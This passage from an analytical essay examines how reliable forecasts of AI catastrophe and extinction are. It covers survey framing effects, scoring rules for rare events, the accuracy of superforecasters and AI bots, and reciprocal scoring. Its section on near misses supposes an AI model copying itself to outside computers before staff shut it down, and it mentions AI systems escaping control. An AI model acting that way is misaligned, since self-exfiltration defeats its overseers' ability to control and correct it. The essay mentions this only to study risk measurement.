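The Institute didn't run the follow-up on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, since most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than the public's could still be very large. For example, a thousandfold drop would lower the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

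Grace and colleagues make a similar argument about the AI researchers they surveyed. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so Grace and colleagues doubt that more examples would make the answers radically lower. But thinking about AI risk doesn't give people practice in distinguishing a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance.

Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then overrate them. The Institute proposed further tests of whether good forecasters contradict themselves when they judge tiny probabilities, and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. It was also testing comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. In November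 2025 a researcher who helped write the first report from the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel said that the panel's surveys also included tests of framing. Neither announcement included results.

Those results could affect policy. According to Morris, some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger. A reader, Stan Pinsent, replied that people who mean 0.000001% are much more likely to say 0.001% than people who mean 0.001% are to say 0.000001%. If so, rounding up would inflate estimates that were already too high.

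### The wording of the extinction question

AI Impacts has tested different wordings on AI researchers. In its 2023 survey, respondents gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

| Stated cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
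| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control shouldn't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general. Yet it was higher, as it had been in 2022, probably because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. The median was twice as high, but this exaggerates the effect because people like round numbers such as 5 and 10. The mean was only a fifth higher, though with groups of this size, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

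The 100-year limit made little difference, and the slightly lower mean could be due to chance. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

A fourth question asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among its possible long-run effects. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was again 5%. As AI Impacts' *FAQ* concludes, a median of at least 5% holds up across the different questions, but all four asked for percentages, so they can't show how researchers would answer in odds. The *FAQ* also raises the concern that people who say 5% may mean something closer to 0.01%.

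AI Impacts found framing effects in its first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports that asking for years and asking for probabilities gave different forecasts, which the researchers averaged. Averaging is reasonable for forecasts a few decades apart, but it wouldn't work for the public's estimates of extinction by AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, because the result depends too much on the type of mean. The ordinary mean is 1%, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 39,000.

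### Disagreement about the same question

Wording can't explain why people disagree when they answer the same question in the same format. In the 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the probability of human extinction by AI before 2100, and the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Some answered exactly zero, which a logarithmic scale can't show.

The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together. Apart from two outliers, their answers for 2100 ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their answers for 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude, so experts who broadly agreed about the century could differ enormously about the next eight years.

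A logarithmic scale makes some of this disagreement look bigger than it is. Forecasters who answer 1 in a million and 1 in a trillion are six orders of magnitude apart, but both may mean "almost impossible". The follow-up with the graduates also suggests that such small numbers aren't stable. A gap between 1% and 50% is less than two orders of magnitude but much harder to dismiss as a difference in how people write small numbers.

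The clearest evidence that experts' beliefs differ is therefore at the higher end, where some were close to certain and others gave 1 in 1,000. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also answered an identical question, and the two camps' estimates remained far apart.

Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the questions in the panel's first three surveys, about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from individual experts' own uncertainty, which they expressed as a range of possible outcomes. Most of the questions were about AI's progress and adoption, so the proportions may be different for catastrophes.

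### Thresholds and horizons side by side

Comparisons between surveys are harder, because the people, the harm and the horizon usually all change together. The panel's ranges in this table run from slow to rapid AI progress, and all figures are medians except the Delphi study's, which is a mean:

| Survey | Respondents | Harm caused by AI | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "dangerous capabilities" only | Experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | 21.5% |
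| Panel, Wave 9 | Experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Panel, Wave 9 | Experts | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.08% to 1% |
| Panel, Wave 9 | Experts | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% to 10% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
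| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction (about 5,000 people left) | 2030 | 0.02% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction (about 5,000 people left) | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction (about 5,000 people left) | 2100 | 0.38% |

Any of these figures could appear in a headline as "the risk of AI catastrophe", although the highest is more than 3,000 times the lowest. Much of that gap does not come from disagreement. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction at 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, a 150-fold difference due entirely to the longer time horizon.

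The answer also depends on who is asked. The median estimate among the tournament's AI experts was roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. Saeri and colleagues' introduction attributes this figure to the tournament's forecasters, but it was not the superforecasters' median.

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments, where the estimated probability of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They attribute the lower figures to stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The definitions differ even more than this comparison suggests, because the Delphi threshold could be met without any deaths.

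### When the rarer event gets the higher number

The Delphi study and Wave 9 can be compared more closely because their horizons nearly match. Wave 9 implies a 15.5% chance (62% × 25%) of its smaller event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from one risk by 2030, even though the Delphi threshold for deaths was 20,000 times Wave 9's. If both groups held the same beliefs, at least six percentage points of the 21.5% would have to come from harms outside Wave 9's definition, such as authoritarian rule or losses that build up over many incidents.

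The type of average could explain the whole difference. AI Impacts' main extinction question had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, because a minority gave very high answers. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%, well below the panel's 15.5%. The Delphi experts saw each other's answers between rounds, which may have reduced the skew. The study's public data could settle this.

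Selection probably also contributes. The panel was broader, whereas the Delphi experts rated only risks within their own expertise, and Saeri and colleagues accept that these may be the risks that worry them most.

AI Impacts has faced similar doubts. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers think the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm by the framing of its questions and its funders' links to effective altruism. AI Impacts has a good response to doubts about who took part. Its invitation didn't mention risk, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%. This doesn't answer the complaint about framing, since those respondents saw the same questions as everyone else.

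Another possible explanation is insensitivity to scale. People may form a general impression of how dangerous AI is and give similar numbers whether the question mentions fifty deaths or a million. Wave 9 offers a partial test, because the same panel estimated the probability of two harms by 2050. The experts gave 62% for the 50-death threshold. For the death of 10% of humanity, they gave 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. The second harm involves about 16 million times as many deaths as the first, but the experts rated it only 12 to 62 times less likely.

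That could be insensitivity or a reasonable belief about AI. Someone who expects AI systems either to stay under control or to escape it completely will think a medium-sized disaster is less likely than a small accident or a global disaster. The tournament's figures fit both readings. The AI experts' estimates of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for one that leaves almost nobody alive suggest that a quarter of AI catastrophes would be that severe.

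Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris, suspects that many forecasters don't take the definition of extinction literally. A population of 5,000 means 99.99994% of people have died. Forecasters may be imagining a loss of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. Grilo suggests asking about several death tolls in between, which would also show whether answers fall smoothly as the toll rises.

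Metaculus forecasters did give greater harm a lower probability, which is the right order and matches the order within Wave 9. Around the start of 2025, the forecast for *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 75% for at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A second question raised the thresholds to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, and the forecast was 25%.

But the second Metaculus event is more serious than the one in Wave 9 on both measures, and it has to result from a malfunction. Forecasters still gave it 25%, against the panel's 15.5% for the Wave 9 event. The comparison is rough, because only 36 people had made forecasts, more than a year before Wave 9 and with a deadline up to a year later. Still, the Delphi study showed the same reversal, also between groups that answered separately. Estimates from the same people are much safer for comparing two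 dangers than estimates from two surveys.

### A share of panellists reported as a probability

Researchers can also misread their own question. In the panel's first report, Murphy and colleagues presented 23% as the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the experts had instead predicted what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

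A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. A panellist who predicts that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" gives the same answer whether barely confident or almost certain of that figure.

The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The expert's best prediction of the share is

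0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% implies only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If nobody would choose "rapid" by mistake, the same answer implies a chance of about 26%.

The Institute asked experts to predict the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, whereas votes can be counted, which lets the organisers reward accurate predictions. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but agreed to say that they concerned the best-matching scenario. The blogger titotal then raised the criticism with the Institute. By early December 2025 the report stated that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

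Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have raised the answers. The Institute's author replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached that scenario's level of progress.

The correction made the report accurate, but it doesn't show what respondents meant. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question, and others may have answered with their own probability of rapid progress. titotal suggested asking first for that probability and then, separately, for the prediction about the panel. Readers could use the first answer immediately, and the Institute could score the second in 2030.

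## Whether a record of accuracy can support these numbers

When two groups answer the same question differently, a natural next step is to compare how often each has been right. Superforecasters have an impressive record. The research programme that discovered them won the forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the programme's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. One competitor was a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

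All those questions had answers that somebody could check fairly soon. Researchers disagree about whether skill on such questions makes a forecast of an AI catastrophe more believable.

### Scoring one forecast

The simplest scoring rule would set a forecaster's score equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 80% would score 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out that this rule isn't proper. Someone who believes the chance is 80% expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points for saying 80%, but 0.8 points for saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

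The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is proper. So is the log score:

Log = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Both are penalties, so lower is better.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' forecast gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and a log score of 3.8, while the experts' forecast gets 0.84 and 2.5. A forecaster who knew nothing and answered 50% would have done much better, with scores of 0.25 and 0.69.

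If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have had the better score. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% still happen about once in 43 forecasts, so one surprise doesn't show who has more skill.

### Why rare events are hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. Even if every forecast was right, this would occur about 5% of the time:

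0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

It takes about 300 resolved forecasts without an event to cast doubt on a probability estimate of 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1%, and almost 800 for 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI.

The Brier score hardly separates such forecasts:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
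| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

If none of the events in 300 questions happens, the two forecasters' total Brier scores differ by only 0.03. Saying 60% instead of 50% for a single event that doesn't happen adds 0.11 to a forecaster's score. One slightly worse forecast about an election can therefore outweigh the difference between the two forecasters over a thousand questions about rare disasters.

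The log score separates forecasts of 0.1% and 1% more clearly. If no events occur over the same 300 questions, the two totals differ by about 2.7. Since e^2.7 is about 15, such a record is about 15 times as likely if the true chance is 0.1% as if it is 1%. The log score also penalizes low forecasts much more heavily when a rare event does happen. A forecast of exactly zero, which some superforecasters gave for extinction by AI, would then get an infinite penalty.

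But no scoring rule can supply the 300 independent cases. If the risk of an AI catastrophe had been 1% a year since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the chance of four years without one would have been 96%. At 10% a year, it would still have been 66%. The systems also change from year to year, so a safe 2025 is weak evidence about 2035.

Philip Tetlock, who led the superforecasting research, accepts much of this. Nassim Taleb and other critics had called the programme a "masquerade" that claims to measure extreme risks, and Tetlock and colleagues replied that this was never its aim. The organisers chose questions about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in Syria in 2013. Nobody had tested whether the same methods of selecting and training forecasters work for rare events. Tetlock and colleagues expect the gains from these methods to fall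 towards zero as events become rarer, though they don't know how quickly.

Even if forecasters' skill did not decline, it would be less useful for rare events. In a rough illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, superforecasters who raise the alarm before half of the events that happen also raise it for 16% of those that don't. Ordinary forecasters who warn of the same share of events raise false alarms for 31% of those that don't happen. If half of all the events happen, 76% of the superforecasters' alarms are correct, against 62% for ordinary forecasters. If only one event in a hundred happens, 3% of the superforecasters' alarms are correct, against 1.6%. The superforecasters' alarms are still about twice as likely to be correct, but nearly all the alarms an official acted on would be false.

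Distance in time is also a problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is far shorter than the roughly 27,000 days until 2100.

### The 38 questions that have resolved

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct test, because the same people answered short-run questions and gave estimates of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of its 172 questions, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

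| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to count the wrong forecasts as one big mistake than as four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

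The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

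Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not, however, beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm.

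The Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. For the same reason, a rule that always predicts no change will have an excellent record on catastrophes until the first one occurs, although it contains no information about them. Hoga and Lehmann describe the opposite problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. People mostly look back at forecasts after a crisis, so someone who always predicts disaster can seem more accurate than a skilled forecaster.

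### From AI progress to AI risk

The Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the rest.

This result undermines any argument that the tournament's short-run scores are a reason to trust the superforecasters' lower estimates or the experts' higher ones. But it doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to judging long-run risk, because a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Suppose the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3, but noise reduces the measured correlation to 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation of 0.15 would be statistically significant only about half the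 time.

The surprises about AI are more relevant than the overall scores, but they don't directly imply a higher risk. In the Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Someone who accepts that ratio and learns that progress is rapid can raise their estimate fivefold at most, which is far less than the 250-fold gap between sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 debate. Most of those sceptics already expected AI to outperform people in nearly every field by 2100, so they could admit they were wrong about speed and still keep a low estimate of the danger.

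A superforecaster who gave a low estimate because they believed AI would improve slowly should have revised it by now.

Some forecasters learn from such mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters guessed far too low. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. In Epoch AI's more recent comparison, median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on the hacking test Cybench.

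The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The results will test forecasts made eight years ahead, only about a tenth of the time covered by the forecasts for 2100.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on short-run questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, known as bots. The table gives the professionals' lead in points per question, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy:

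| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that two equally accurate teams would differ by at least as much as the professionals and bots did that summer about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. After the spring round, Metaculus cautioned that a gap too small to be significant doesn't prove a tie. With only 99 shared questions, the data were compatible with a professional lead of almost five points or a bot lead of more than two.

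On ForecastBench, a separate comparison, several AI systems have become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, which is not how they normally forecast.

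Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but its complaint about copying is serious. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on some prediction-market questions, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they saw and none demonstrably beat it.

A bot's record of accuracy on Metaculus does not validate its estimate of AI catastrophe. Metaculus's spring questions resolved within months and included one on how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A bot that does well by finding and weighing published forecasts can't find an accurate market price for extinction. If it reads that AI experts estimate 3% and superforecasters estimate 0.38%, and then answers 1%, it has added no evidence.

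Bots could nevertheless make very low probabilities easier to test, because they can make 3,000 careful forecasts of unlikely events, which a person can't easily do. Developers can also give a bot only the information available on some past date and test it on what happened next, which, as the Hindustan Times points out, is impossible with people. They would have to make sure that the underlying model hadn't already learned the outcomes in training. A good result would show that the bot's 0.1% forecasts are reliable for events like bank failures or floods. That would be some reason to take its forecasts about AI more seriously, but AI catastrophe has no comparable history on which to base them.

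### Near misses and smaller harms

Forecasters could instead build a record on events that would come before a catastrophe or resemble a smaller one. A near miss might be an AI model copying itself to outside computers before staff shut it down. Such events can settle some disagreements quickly.

Suppose Ann puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and Ben puts it at 0.01%. Both think that one near miss in a hundred turns into a catastrophe. Ann should then expect about one near miss a year, and Ben one a century. Five years without a near miss would have a 0.7% chance under Ann's estimate and a 95% chance under Ben's. If we counted only catastrophes, we would need about 500 years without one to doubt Ann's estimate as much.

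The shortcut depends entirely on the one-in-a-hundred ratio. If Ann thinks an AI system able to escape will succeed half the time, she expects a near miss only once in 50 years, so five years without one are little evidence against her estimate. Nobody can measure the ratio until some near misses have become catastrophes. The shortcut also works only if people report near misses, and companies may prefer not to.

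The evidence for this remedy is mixed so far. Steinhardt's experiment suggests that regular feedback can improve forecasts of AI progress. But in the 2023 debate, one of the best intermediate questions participants found would have narrowed the gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point. Karger and colleagues accept that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, but argue that they would still be worthwhile.

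Tetlock and colleagues make a similar case with the Covid-19 pandemic. They ask what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 if early warning signs had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, and whether that president would have acted sooner on advice from people with a proven record. For AI, a forecaster who had correctly predicted several safeguard failures would deserve more attention when predicting the next one. That record would help decide how to spend this year's safety budget, even if it does not settle the figure for 2100.

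### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts let people check part of an argument early. By 2030 we should know roughly how fast AI has progressed, and we can then drop the forecasts for scenarios that didn't happen, though nobody can score them. The remaining forecasts may be as hard to check as before, since the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 1% even with rapid progress.

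They are also easy to misread as forecasts of what a policy would do. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of a forecaster who believes that mask mandates save lives but predicts more Covid deaths if the government imposes one, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. Some invented figures show how large the distortion can be:

| Outbreak | Chance | Chance of a mandate | Deaths with mandate | Deaths without |
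|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 150,000 | 200,000 |

The mandate saves lives in both cases. Yet the correct forecast is 430,000 deaths with a mandate and 280,000 without one, because a mandate is a sign that the outbreak is severe. A forecast of AI catastrophe "if governments require licences" could mislead in the same way if governments would require them only after a frightening accident.

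Karger and colleagues would instead tell forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters would then be estimating the policy's effect, which is what an official wants to know. But nobody can observe the same world with and without the policy, so organisers need some other way to reward good answers.

### Rewards for predicting other forecasters

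Their solution is reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict each other's answers. To test it, they asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, for the end of that month. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different ways of winning a $100 prize, and also asked 17 superforecasters. Errors are in standard deviations from the average of the prize-draw group, and lower is better:

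| How participants could win | Median error |
|---|---|
| Random prize draw | −0.34 |
| Accurate forecasts | −0.53 |
| Predicting the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters, paid for accuracy | −0.87 |

People who tried to predict the superforecasters' forecasts were as accurate as those who tried to predict the outcome. They did slightly worse on a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, but still beat the prize-draw group.

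This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder on questions about the coming month, but weaker evidence that it would do so on questions about catastrophes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) notes that the experiment departed from the original idea, in which two groups predict each other. The superforecasters were trying to predict real outcomes, which kept their answers tied to the facts. For extinction by 2100, each group would have only the other's answers to predict.

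Two groups can then agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same forecast for pandemic deaths in the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. The researchers suggest including at least one person known to work hard, so that the others have to work hard to match them. But this assumes that careful people will reach the same answer, and they haven't done so on AI.

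Rewards for agreement can also discourage people from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two players win if they give a photograph the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, an AI researcher with unpublished evidence of danger would do better to ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams don't help with evidence that a company keeps secret.

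In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Reciprocal scoring would lower their scores for this even if they were right about AI.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check and found the evidence for them "limited and generally weak", partly because participants often can't understand how they earn the reward. The most relevant positive result comes from Pavel Atanasov and colleagues' 2025 study of low-probability events. Scoring people against a pooled forecast made them more accurate than offering no reward did, and worked about as well as the Brier score.

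Researchers have tried the same approach on language models. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* scores each model against the pooled forecasts of other models, and these scores correlate strongly with the models' scores once the outcomes are known. That would let developers compare forecasters in a day instead of months. But the method works only where the pooled forecast is close to the truth, and nobody can check that for AI catastrophe.
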